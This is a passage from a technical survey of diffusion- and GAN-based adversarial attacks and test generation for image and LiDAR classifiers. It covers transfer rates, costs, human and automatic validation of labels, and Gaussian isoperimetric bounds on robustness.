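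The absolute transfer rates are probably too high, because some images would have been misclassified without any attack. Collins and colleagues report a clean error rate of 5.7% for real photographs, but the rate for unguided Stable Diffusion images looks closer to 30%. Images made with plain guidance fooled the other networks 31% of the time, though they should transfer about as badly as PGD's if plain guidance only adds faint patterns. When ResNet-50 averaged its answers over cropped, rotated and grey copies of each image, plain guidance's success rate against it fell from 99.6% to 35.2%, and PGD's fell to 14.5%. With NatADiff's weakest guidance, 38% of 50 images fooled ResNet-50 and 33% fooled the other networks, so the choice of target hardly mattered. The gap between NatADiff and plain guidance is more trustworthy than the absolute rates, because both methods use the same generator.

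The transformation test indirectly supports the idea that the images fool classifiers with cues from the wrong class. NatADiff's success with random targets fell only from 96.9% to 85.7%, so the errors depend on something more robust than a pixel pattern. Visible traces of the target class also appear in the images. In plots of ResNet-50's internal features, NatADiff's images fall between the two classes, but any image pushed towards one of that network's decision boundaries might do the same. A more direct test would paint out the suspected cue and check whether the classifier then predicts the correct class.

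Collins and colleagues used FID to compare the generated images with ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong, with mixed results. NatADiff's images were closer to ImageNet-A than those from plain guidance when the targets were random (77.3 against 92.4), but slightly further away when the targets were similar (95.9 against 92.7), the setting that gave the best transfer. With random targets and ViT-H, a large transformer, the images also contained visible defects, which the researchers say inflated the success rate.

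### ScoreAdv and the reference image

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, use the same guided update as AdvDiff and also change the starting noise between rounds. Their addition is an optional reference photograph. A method called ScoreCAM covers up parts of the photograph to find the regions that matter for its label, which gives a mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1. At each step, the sampler adds the right amount of noise to the photograph and blends it in:

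$$x_{t-1}=(1-m)\odot\tilde x_{t-1}+m\odot x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}.$$

Here $\tilde x_{t-1}$ is the guided image and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. The regions that show the object come mostly from the photograph, and the sampler is less constrained elsewhere. The method therefore uses an original image with a known label again.

Huang and Tang tested ScoreAdv on ten ImageNet classifiers, attacking four directly. It fooled ResNet-50 97.6% of the time, VGG19 100%, Inception-v3 93.4% and ViT-B 88.7%. Images made against one of these four fooled the other nine classifiers 50% to 57% of the time on average, compared with 44% to 50% for AdvDiff. Part of this lead comes from two MLP-Mixer networks, which also misclassified many of the other attacks' images. For images made against VGG19, excluding those two reduces the lead from 7.2 to 2.7 percentage points.

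ScoreAdv had an FID of 44.9, slightly better than AdvDiffuser's 45.4. AdvDiffuser is a diffusion attack that inserts PGD steps into sampling. The comparison does not include AdvDiff.

These results seem to describe the version with a reference photograph. When Huang and Tang compared ways of making the mask, their standard method had exactly the same success rates and FID as in the main experiments. They also report structural similarity, which is measured against an original image. It is therefore unclear how well ScoreAdv does from noise alone.

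ScoreAdv can also attack face recognition by guiding a generated face until the system matches it to a chosen person. On one set of faces, images made against one recogniser fooled another, MobileFace, 97.5% of the time, while the best rival method reached 24.0%. Such high transfer might mean that the generated face resembles the chosen person, in which case the match is arguably not an error.

Transfer rates from different papers can't be compared directly. AdvDiff's targeted images, made against ResNet-50, fooled Inception-v3 14.9% of the time in Dai and colleagues' tests, 35.0% in Collins and colleagues' tests and 47.2% in Huang and Tang's. For NatADiff, Collins and colleagues report 60.1%, while Huang and Tang report 18.7%.

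### Noise or a photograph as the starting point

Many diffusion attacks modify an existing photograph rather than generate a new image. Some run the DDIM steps backwards on the photograph to find a starting noise that nearly reproduces it, then alter that noise. Others edit the photograph with written instructions. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) use a language model to propose changes of background, weather or material, and an image editor to make them. They distinguish this from methods that start from random noise, which produce "a new image of the same concept". The survey mentioned above lists AdvDiff, NatADiff and ScoreAdv under the same heading as a method that runs PGD on an existing image.

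| Method | Starting point | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | random noise | class given to the generator |
| NatADiff | random noise | text prompt |
| ScoreAdv, as mainly tested | random noise and a photograph | class and photograph |
| Adversary preferences alignment | noise recovered from a photograph | photograph |
| Song, Go and Jung's attack | photograph | photograph |

Putting both groups in one table hides a difference in baselines. Collins and colleagues compare NatADiff with ACA, which alters the recovered noise of a photograph. Against the eight other networks, ACA averaged 49.6% and NatADiff with random targets 51.8%, but ACA began with photographs that those networks misclassified only 5.7% of the time. If they misclassify about 30% of unguided Stable Diffusion images, ACA's attack added roughly twice as many errors as NatADiff's.

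An edited photograph also has to stay close to the original, so the preference-alignment paper fine-tunes the diffusion model on the photograph before attacking.

### LiDAR scans

Guidance also works on data other than photographs, such as the laser scans from cars in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (July 2026). Each scan is stored as a range image with 64 rows and 1,024 columns, where each pixel holds the distance to whatever the laser hit. The attack targets a segmentation network, which labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on. The generator receives a complete map of labels from a real drive and produces a matching scan, so each pixel has an intended label.

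The attack runs 50 DDIM steps and leaves the first half alone so that the scene can take shape. After each later step it moves the code $z$ a fixed distance $s$ in the direction that raises the segmentation loss:

$$z_{t-1}=z^{\text{DDIM}}_{t-1}+s\,\frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|}.$$

Because the sampler is deterministic, running it without guidance from the same starting noise gives an exact clean counterpart for every adversarial scan. Comparing the two separates the effect of guidance from errors that would have happened anyway. This comparison would have improved the photograph experiments above.

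The researchers made 1,024 scans to attack the network CENet and also tested them on another network, RangeNet++. They measured accuracy by the overlap between prediction and label, which for each class is the number of pixels both assign to it divided by the number either assigns to it. SegPGD is a perturbation attack designed for segmentation, and $\epsilon$ limits its change to each pixel. The realism distance works like FID.

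| Attack | Fall in overlap, CENet | Fall in overlap, RangeNet++ | Distance from real scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106.9 |
| Guidance, $s=3$ | 25.7% | 18.7% | 98.6 |
| Guidance, $s=6$ | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| Guidance, $s=10$ | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| SegPGD, $\epsilon=0.004$ | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, $\epsilon=0.016$ | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |

The paper emphasises that guidance at $s=6$ transfers better than SegPGD at $\epsilon=0.004$, with similar realism. But SegPGD at $\epsilon=0.016$ beats every guidance setting on both networks, and its scans are still about as close to real ones as the clean generated scans are. Guidance does offer a different kind of failure, with smooth changes to the scene instead of fine noise.

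Those smooth changes make the labels less certain. Guidance at $s=6$ moved the scanned points several times further than SegPGD did at $\epsilon=0.016$. CENet's overlap for cars fell from 42.1 to 5.8, but if the guidance also distorted or removed some cars, part of that fall is due to the generator. Both networks already did poorly on the clean scans, with an average overlap of 9.2 for CENet and 18.9 for RangeNet++. CENet's 46.8% fall was therefore from 9.2 to 4.9.

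### The price of guidance

Guidance is much slower than perturbing an existing image. Collins and colleagues measured 0.3 seconds per image for PGD, 13.5 for plain guidance and 103 for NatADiff. NatADiff uses 200 sampling steps, and time travel runs 60 of them five times, for a total of 440 steps. Each step needs three noise predictions, and most also need a gradient through the image decoder and the classifier. If an attempt fails, the whole process has to be repeated. In its own paper, AdvDiff took 9.2 seconds per ImageNet image, slightly less than the 11.2 seconds for latent search in BigGAN.

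Stronger guidance also makes samples less realistic. In NatADiff's tests against ResNet-50, raising the strength from 20 to 200 increased success from 38% to 96%, but FID rose from 234 to 319. (FID runs high with only 50 images, so these values aren't comparable with those above.) AdvDiff measures strength on a different scale. It normally uses 0.7 on ImageNet, and at 10 its images fill with noisy texture. Starting guidance later makes samples more realistic but weakens the attack. In the LiDAR experiments with $s=10$, guiding only the last quarter of the steps instead of the last half cut the distance to real scans from 136 to 117, but the fall in RangeNet++'s overlap also shrank from 58% to 36%.

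*DPAC* (2025) tries to make the trade-off less severe by splitting the classifier's gradient $h$ in two. Let $u=\nabla\log p_t(x)$ be the direction in which images become more probable under the diffusion model. The part of $h$ along $u$ changes how probable the image is, so the method removes it and keeps

$$h_\perp=h-\frac{h\cdot u}{\|u\|^2}\,u.$$

A small step along $h_\perp$ still makes the wrong answer more likely but leaves the image about as probable as before. For larger steps this holds only approximately.

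All these methods need gradients from the target or from a substitute. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) replaces the gradients with queries that return the target's output scores, and tailors each image to that target. Its attack beat the strongest transfer-based attacks in success and image quality, including on adversarially trained models.

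Unlike plain sampling, guidance also doesn't produce a representative sample of failures, so a 99% success rate doesn't measure how often the classifier fails on ordinary draws. Estimating that failure rate would require weights like those Subedi and colleagues use for rare weather.

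## Checking that a generated input has the label it was meant to have

In plain sampling, latent search and guided diffusion, an input counts as a failure of the target classifier when the classifier's prediction differs from the intended label, even though the generator may have produced an input that doesn't match that label.

### When generator errors outnumber classifier errors

Suppose a conditional generator draws the wrong class 2% of the time, so that 200 of 10,000 generated inputs have the wrong label. If the classifier classifies all 200 correctly, it disagrees with the intended label on each one. If it also errs on 1% of the other 9,800 inputs, that adds 98 disagreements. The tester then keeps 298 inputs, of which only 98, or 33%, are real failures, even though 98% of all the generated inputs have the right label.

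If $v$ is the validity over all draws and $q$ is the classifier's error rate on valid inputs, the share of real failures is

$$\frac{vq}{vq+(1-v)}.$$

The share falls so far because a badly drawn input is much more likely than a valid one to cause a disagreement. In the example, the probabilities are 100% and 1%, so keeping only the inputs that cause disagreements multiplies the odds that an input is bad by 100, from 2:98 to 200:98.

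The problem is worse for more accurate classifiers. If the classifier's error rate were 0.1%, only about 5% of the disagreements would be real failures, compared with 91% at an error rate of 20%. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, mention a related finding from their earlier work that inputs generated to make a good classifier fail were more likely to be unrecognisable than those generated for a poor one.

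The calculation assumes that the classifier never errs on a mislabelled input. If the generator produces a 1 when asked for a 7 and the classifier calls it a 7, the classifier is wrong but agrees with the intended label. A tester who looks only at disagreements will miss such cases, though they should be rare because the two errors have to match.

An attack raises $q$, so real failures make up more of the disagreements. This is why Dunn and colleagues' labels looked better after fine-tuning. But an attack can also lower $v$, because turning an image of a 5 into an image of a 6 is an easy way to make a classifier output 6.

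Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to blame the classifier for most disagreements. They consider a random linear map from $m$ inputs to $n$ outputs, whose weights are independent and no larger than $K$. If each input moves by at most $\epsilon$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the average change per output is at most

$$4\epsilon K\sqrt{\frac{m\,(m\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta))}{n}}+\epsilon K m.$$

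A generator has few inputs and many outputs, and a classifier has the reverse. The bound at 95% probability is about $112\,\epsilon K$ for a generator that turns 100 latent entries into 784 pixels, and about $1{,}612\,\epsilon K$ for a classifier that turns 784 pixels into ten scores. The classifier should therefore be more easily disturbed than the generator.

Song and colleagues say they haven't proved this for nonlinear networks. Other reasons to doubt it are that trained networks don't have random weights and that a small average change per pixel can still turn a 4 into a 9. The argument also starts from an image that has the right label, so it doesn't apply to the 200 draws that had the wrong label from the start.

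### Asking people for the label

Song and colleagues showed each generated image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and took the majority answer as the true label. The workers saw ten images at a time and clicked a class for each, or "N/A" if the image wasn't legitimate or didn't fit any class. In a calibration run on real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels. Song and colleagues used digits and faces because these are less ambiguous to label than the images in FashionMNIST or CIFAR-10.

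The calibration run shows that the procedure works on clear images. It doesn't show whether workers click "N/A" when they should, because every real digit has a label. A majority vote also hides much individual error. If five independent workers were each right a little over 92% of the time, their majority would be right on 99.6% of images, but all five would be right on only about two thirds. All five workers agreed on only about 40% to 55% of the generated images, depending on the dataset, so many of these images were probably harder to read than real ones.

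In Song and colleagues' realism test, people tried to pick the synthetic image out of a pair. They succeeded 76.8% of the time for generated digits and 92.9% of the time for PGD's, but these rates include lucky guesses. If people guessed at random whenever they couldn't spot the synthetic image, they really spotted it in 54% and 86% of the pairs. Realism doesn't show that an image has the intended label, because a tester who asks for a 7 could get a perfectly realistic 1.

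A tester can estimate the rate of real failures by having people label a random sample of the disagreements. In the example above, they could label 100 of the 298. If 33 of these have the intended label, the estimated rate of real failures is 33% of 2.98%, or 0.98% of all draws, with an uncertainty range of about 0.7% to 1.3%. The sample has to come from the disagreements because a random 100 of all draws would contain only about three of them.

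### SCOOTER and images without a reference

Fazlija and colleagues developed SCOOTER because earlier human evaluations of unrestricted attacks hadn't produced statistically sound results. It measures whether people notice that somebody has modified an image. Participants come from the recruitment site Prolific and go through three stages:

1. They read five colour-blindness plates, and one mistake disqualifies them.
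2. They look at six pairs of images and must find the edited image in at least five.
3. They rate 106 images from $-2$ (definitely modified) to $+2$ (definitely real). Fifty are real, 50 are adversarial and six check attention. Failing two of the six disqualifies a participant.

To show that an attack is imperceptible, researchers have to show that the average ratings for real and adversarial images differ by less than 0.2 points. An ordinary significance test can't do this, because a small study may fail to detect even a large difference. SCOOTER therefore uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above $0.2$ and one to rule out a difference below $-0.2$.

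Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks that alter ImageNet photographs, three by changing colours and three with diffusion models. Of the 599 people they invited, 346 provided usable ratings, between 50 and 74 people for each attack. All six attacks failed the test by a wide margin. The gap between the ratings of real and adversarial images ranged from 1.1 points for AdvPP, the least visible attack, to 2.7 for Natural Color Fool, the most visible. Natural Color Fool also fooled the classifier most often, on 92% of images, compared with only 8% for AdvPP. Because the classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the attacks may have needed more visible changes than they would against an ordinary network.

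Cheaper substitutes for human raters did poorly. A combined score from eight automatic measures of image quality and variety ranked Natural Color Fool first and two diffusion attacks, AdvPP and ACA, last, almost the reverse of the human raters' order. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could rate a full set of images for about \$5, compared with \$293 for human raters. It rated 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks negatively, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's.

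Much of the protocol would also work for images drawn from a prior. Participants rate each image on its own and may never see the photograph it came from, so a researcher could compare generated images with any real images of the same classes. The screening, attention checks and equivalence test would need no changes.

SCOOTER's participants never say what an image shows. Fazlija and colleagues require an adversarial image to keep its label, but they start from photographs of one clear object and don't test with people whether the label still fits. For a sampled image, the label is the main uncertainty. To check it, participants would have to choose a class or "none of these" for each image, with real images and deliberately unreadable ones mixed in as checks. An equivalence test could then show whether people agree with the intended label nearly as often for generated images as for real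 ones.

In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) start from random noise and adjust an auxiliary network attached to a diffusion model until the image makes the target fail. People then separately rate whether the image keeps its label, how realistic it is and how unsure they are.

### How often test generators keep the label

Riccio and Tonella had 220 people check the output of five test generators. The target classifier had apparently misclassified all the inputs, with 100 per generator for MNIST and SVHN (intended label 5) and 20 for ImageNet (intended label "pizza"). Two people looked at each image and chose a class or said that it showed none. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if people can confidently give it any label from the task, and they measure separately whether that label is the intended one. The last column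 below combines the two measures to show validity in the sense that the true label matches the intended one.

| Dataset | Generator | What it changes | Recognisable | Intended label, if recognisable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DLFuzz | pixels | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST | SINVAD | latent vector | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | activations inside a GAN | 99% | 54% | 53% |
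| SVHN | DLFuzz | pixels | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| SVHN | SINVAD | latent vector | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | activations inside a GAN | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | pixels | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | latent vector | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | activations inside a GAN | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On SVHN, SINVAD produced house numbers that people could read, but hardly any of them were still 5s. Riccio and Tonella suggest that this happened because SINVAD, unlike Feature Perturbations, doesn't keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training. The ImageNet figures are based on very few images. The two assessors agreed on only ten of SINVAD's 20 images, so its 83% is five out of six.

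Maryam and colleagues ran a similar check with 364 people on images from a latent search. Their GANs and diffusion models started from sampled latent vectors, and the target classifier classified every starting image correctly. The results below are for the larger of their two search steps.

| Dataset | Generator | Apparent failures | Recognisable | With the intended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
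| MNIST | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 (44%) |
| MNIST | diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 (14%) |
| SVHN | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 (18%) |
| SVHN | diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 (7%) |
| CIFAR-10 | diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 (43%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 71 | 23 (27%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 (53%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 (44%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 (86%) |

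The percentages are shares of all apparent failures, including images on which the two assessors disagreed. On SVHN, the search with a diffusion model produced an image that fooled the classifier from every starting image, but people confirmed the intended label for only four of the 95 results. The classifier had recognised the intended class in every starting image, so the search probably caused most of the lost labels, rather than bad initial samples. Diffusion models did best on photographs and worst on digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion, which learned from colour images, adapted poorly to the greyscale MNIST digits.

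Truncation, which moves latent vectors towards their average, can prevent some bad images. When Merabishvili and colleagues moved the vectors 40% of the way, 20 of 25 MNIST images were accepted, compared with 11 without truncation. This was the best result among several settings. The accepted images were also more alike, as the average perceptual distance between them fell from 0.194 to 0.152.

### Automatic checks

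Having people check labels is slow and expensive, so most testers want an automatic filter to run first. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes automatic checks that measure how similar a new input is to the one it was made from. These checks don't work for an input generated by sampling directly from the prior, because there is no original input to compare it with.

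A tester can check the label directly with a second classifier, keeping a disagreement only if that classifier gives the intended label. Of the 298 disagreements, a second classifier with independent errors of 1% would keep about 97 of the 98 real failures and two of the 200 generator errors, so 98% of the remaining inputs would be real failures. If it shared half of the target's errors, it would keep only 49 real failures. These would still make up 96% of the remaining inputs, but the tester would lose the failures that many classifiers have in common.

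The greater danger is using a checker that helped to produce the inputs. The auxiliary classifier used to train the generator may accept many images of the wrong class, because training pushed the generator towards images that this classifier accepts. If it accepted half of the 200 generator errors, fewer than half of the remaining inputs would be real failures. Merabishvili and colleagues keep a starting image only if the target classifier itself assigns it the intended class with enough confidence. This removes many bad draws, but also every clear starting image that the target misclassifies.

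Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, check whether an input resembles the training data. They train a VAE on the target's training set, with a decoder that gives a mean $\hat\mu$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2$ for every pixel. The score is the average log-density of an input $x$ under its reconstructions,

$$R(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[\log \mathcal{N}\big(x;\hat\mu(z),\hat\sigma^2(z)\big)\big].$$

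Familiar inputs score high because the VAE reconstructs them well. Dola and colleagues set the threshold at the value that best separates the scores of real test images from those of an unrelated dataset, such as FashionMNIST's images of clothes for a digit classifier. The two error rates were 0.3% and 1.4% on MNIST, and 2.4% and 6.2% on SVHN.

With this method, they rejected 42% of the tests from three generators that alter existing images, but the rejection rate depended heavily on the density model. The VAE rejected between less than 1% and 46% of DLFuzz's MNIST images, depending on the target classifier. PixelCNN++, which computes an image's density pixel by pixel, rejected all of them. Riccio and Tonella's human assessors recognised every DLFuzz digit they agreed on, so a rejected image may be unusual but still recognisable.

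Dola and colleagues also added the VAE's score to the objective of one test generator, which then produced 5.6 times as many valid MNIST inputs. But they used the same VAE to decide which inputs were valid, so the count may include invalid inputs that the VAE wrongly accepts, a risk whenever the checker also guides the search.

Riccio and Tonella compared Dola's validator and a similar one, SelfOracle, with human judgement. SelfOracle uses a VAE's reconstruction error and sets its threshold from the training data alone. Riccio and Tonella describe the average accuracy of 78% as a good match with people. But people recognised most of the images, so accepting every image would have given an average accuracy of about 88%.

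The results are worst for generators that use a latent space. People rejected 26 of the images from SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, but both validators accepted all 26. This makes sense because a generative model learns to produce images with the same low-level features that a VAE learns to reconstruct.

The validators also rejected digits that people could read. DeepXplore, which alters pixels, left MNIST digits on backgrounds that weren't completely black. People could usually read them, but both validators rejected most of the readable ones because the training images have pure black backgrounds. For SVHN, DeepJanus drew digits in black and white, and both validators rejected all 46 that people could read. But on ImageNet, the validators accepted everything, including incoherent patchworks, because their VAEs had learned such a wide range of image features that they could reconstruct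 almost anything.

A density model can assign higher density to images from another dataset than to images like those it was trained on. Dola and colleagues note that this may happen when a VAE trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles is given images of house numbers. They chose MNIST and SVHN for their experiments because models trained on these datasets don't have this problem.

Even a perfect density model would not check the label, because $R(x)$ doesn't depend on the label $y$. A well-drawn 1 passes whether the tester asked for a 1 or a 5, and every SINVAD image for SVHN passed both validators although only 8% had the intended label. A tester could train a density model for each class and see which one fits the image best, but that would be another classifier, and it would make its own mistakes.

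### Inputs without one clear label

Some inputs have more than one defensible label, like the digit from SINVAD that could be a 4 or a 9. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) defines an input as truly ambiguous if human experts judge that it could belong to several classes, and presents a way to generate such inputs by gradient-guided sampling in an autoencoder's latent space.

If people labeling a generated digit split evenly between 4 and 9, the classifier isn't clearly wrong to answer 4, but it is wrong to answer 3, even though the digit has no single true label. If it answers 4 with 99% confidence, the label is defensible but the confidence is too high. The share of people who would give the classifier's answer is therefore more informative than a yes-or-no judgment of whether that answer is correct. The classifier clearly fails when almost everyone would give the same label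 and it gives a different one.

A majority vote works badly for such inputs. The table assumes five independent votes per image and workers who each label the clear image correctly 95% of the time. The evenly split image could equally be a 4 or a 9.

| Votes required for the intended label | Evenly split image accepted | Clear image accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 98% |
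| 5 of 5 | 3% | 77% |

Under Song and colleagues' rule, an image that splits the judges evenly has a 50% chance of counting as a success for the attack. Requiring four votes removes most such images and loses few clear ones. Brown and colleagues' contest is stricter still, requiring all judges to agree. That suits a contest with a prize, but it would make a tester's estimate of the failure rate too low.

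A single automatic filter is unlikely to catch both ambiguous and unrecognisable inputs. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* compares several "supervisors", programs that warn when a classifier's input is uncertain. The supervisors best at detecting ambiguity did worse on invalid, unfamiliar and adversarial inputs, and vice versa.

Many evaluations drop the disputed images. Riccio and Tonella discarded 24% to 32% of the SVHN images because one assessor saw a digit and the other didn't. Two assessors who read different digits still counted as agreeing that the image was valid. Of the 100 SVHN images from Feature Perturbations, people agreed that 61 showed a digit and 14 didn't, and they disagreed about the other 25. About 28 of the 61 kept the intended label, which gives the 46% in the table. For a tester who wants the share of all 100 apparent failures that people confirmed, the figure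 is about 28%. The tester can examine the 25 disputed images separately to see whether the classifier was suitably unsure about them.

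## How robust a classifier can be to generated inputs

A developer can retrain a classifier on generated inputs that people have confirmed it gets wrong. Retraining lowers the failure rate, but an attacker who searches near a sampled latent vector needs to find only one remaining failure. With a Gaussian prior, the failure rate by itself limits how far away the nearest failure can be.

### Why most latent vectors have a failure nearby

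Let $A$ be the set of latent vectors whose decoded inputs the classifier gets wrong, so that a draw lands in $A$ with probability $p$, the failure rate. Let $A_t$ contain every latent vector within distance $t$ of $A$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is

$$\Pr(z\in A_t)\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+t\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For $p=1\%$ and $t=3$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is $-2.33$ and $\Phi(0.67)$ is 75%. At least three quarters of all draws therefore lie within distance 3 of a failure. The length of the latent vector doesn't appear in the formula, so this holds in any dimension.

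Suppose the classifier fails whenever one coordinate of $z$ exceeds 2.33, which happens in 1% of draws. A draw is within a distance of 3 of a failure if that coordinate exceeds $-0.67$, which happens in 75% of draws. Borell (1975) and Sudakov and Tsirelson (1978) proved that this is the lowest possible percentage for any classifier that fails on 1% of draws.

| Failure rate | Draws within 1 of a failure, at least | Within 3 | Within 5 | Distance that covers half of all draws |
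|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 75% | 99.6% | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 24% | 90% | 3.7 |
| 0.0001% | 0.009% | 4% | 60% | 4.8 |

Cutting the failure rate by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the distance in the last column. A distance of 3 is short for some generators and long for others. Two latent vectors drawn independently in 100 dimensions are about 14 apart. Stable Diffusion's starting noise has a length of about 128, so a step of 3 changes it by about 2%. In a VAE with 9 latent dimensions, a step of 3 is as long as a typical latent vector and could change the whole image.

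A nearby failure can still be hard to find. In the example where failure depends on one of 100 coordinates, a step of length 3 in a random direction raises the chance of failure from 1% to only 1.3%, because most of the step goes into the other 99 coordinates. The attacker needs gradients or many queries to find the right direction.

The inequality also applies to the generator's own mistakes. If a conditional generator produces the wrong class in 1% of draws, at least 75% of latent vectors lie within distance 3 of one that produces the wrong class. A search that moves that far can end at either a generator error or a classifier error. For the inequality to describe real classifier failures, $p$ must count only errors on inputs that have the intended label. If only a third of a 1% error rate comes from real failures, the guaranteed share within distance 3 falls from 75% to 61%.

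### From latent vectors to images

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, turn this into a statement about images. They assume that the generator is smooth: moving the latent vector by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $\omega(t)$, for some increasing function $\omega$. Let $r(x)$ be the smallest change that turns a generated image $x$ into another generator output with a different prediction, and let $P_i$ be the share of draws that the classifier assigns to class $i$. Then for any classifier with $K$ classes,

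$$\Pr\big(r(x)\le\eta\big)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\Phi\big(a_i+\omega^{-1}(\eta)\big)-\Phi(a_i)\Big],\qquad a_i=\Phi^{-1}(1-P_i).$$

The proof applies the isoperimetric inequality once per class. For class $i$, $A$ is the set of all latent vectors predicted as another class, which has probability $1-P_i=\Phi(a_i)$. Expanding $A$ by a distance $t$ raises its probability to at least $\Phi(a_i+t)$. The added vectors all belong to class $i$ and lie within $t$ of a vector with a different prediction. Summing over the classes gives a lower bound on the share of latent vectors close to a boundary, and the generator's smoothness converts the latent distance into an image distance.

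With two equally common classes, at least 68% of latent samples lie within distance 1 of a point that the classifier labels differently. With ten equally common classes, at least 89% do, so small changes are more effective when there are more classes.

If no class takes up more than half of the draws, the bound simplifies to

$$\Pr\big(r(x)\le\eta\big)\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2}.$$

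Suppose a latent step of length $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$. Then a perturbation of size $2L$ is enough to change the classifier's label for at least 83% of images. If we rescale the images so that their typical length is about $\sqrt d$, like that of the $d$-dimensional latent vectors, and $L$ is 1, this perturbation is 20% of the image's length for $d=100$ but only 2% for $d=10{,}000$.

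The theorem bounds the distance to a different prediction, which need not be an error. Even a perfect classifier has to switch from 4 to 9 somewhere, so the theorem also applies to people, as Fawzi and colleagues conclude. If people resist small changes, a very smooth generator with a very long latent vector can't describe natural images. At $d=100$, Fawzi and colleagues see no contradiction with human robustness yet.

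The test of the bound used a GAN with 100 latent dimensions. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the generated images can be changed to get a different prediction, as a percentage of the typical length of a latent vector or an image. "Generated images only" means that the changed image must also be an output of the generator.

| Dataset and classifier | Ordinary error | Latent distance | Image distance, generated images only | Image distance, any change |
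|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, upper bound for any classifier | – | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| SVHN, LeNet | 11% | 0.61% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, upper bound for any classifier | – | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

In latent space, the bound is two to five times the measured robustness of these classifiers. In image space, it is 11 to 17 times the measured robustness when the altered image must be one the generator can produce, and the ratio is higher when any change is allowed. Fawzi and colleagues think their estimate of the generator's smoothness makes the image-space bound too loose.

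The last two rows matter most for generated inputs. Adversarial training against small pixel changes made the classifier about ten times as resistant to arbitrary changes, but increased the latent distance by only a fifth. It also raised the classifier's error on ordinary inputs from 3.9% to 16%. The small gain in latent distance is consistent with the results of latent search, which fools adversarially trained classifiers most of the time.

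Robustness also depends on the boundary's shape. The bound is tight when the classifier divides the latent space with a flat boundary, but a classifier whose class regions are scattered is much more vulnerable. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with a latent space whose classes alternate like the squares of a chessboard. In 100 dimensions, by their formula, at least 95% of draws lie within 0.03 of the other class, compared with 2.4% for a single flat boundary between two equal classes.

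They also prove that any classifier can gain resistance to arbitrary changes by replacing an image with the generator's nearest output and classifying that output. The smallest change that fools the modified classifier is then at least half of $r(x)$. This defence does not help against inputs sampled from the same generator, because the nearest output is the input itself, so the modified classifier repeats the original's errors.

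Another theorem shows that adversarial examples can transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of the draws and neither assigns too many to one class, a single small change alters both predictions for almost as many images as for one classifier. The guaranteed share of images falls by only $2\delta$. For a change of size $2L$ and 1% disagreement, it falls from 83% to 81%.

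### What changes with a conditional generator

The bound of Fawzi and colleagues needs different classes to be neighbours in one latent space. A conditional generator takes the class as a separate input, so no change to $z$ is supposed to turn a 3 into an 8. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, therefore measure the distance to an error instead of the distance to another prediction. If the classifier errs on a share $\alpha$ of each class, then the share of images with an error within image distance $\epsilon$ is at least

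$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\frac{\epsilon}{L}\Big)-\delta.$$

$L$ is the most that the image changes per unit of latent distance, except around a small share $\delta$ of latent vectors. If a classifier has an error rate of $\alpha=5\%$, attacks can change an image by up to $\epsilon=L$, and $\delta$ is negligible, the classifier can be right on at most 74% of images under attack. The bound does not limit a classifier without errors, since $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ goes to minus infinity as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

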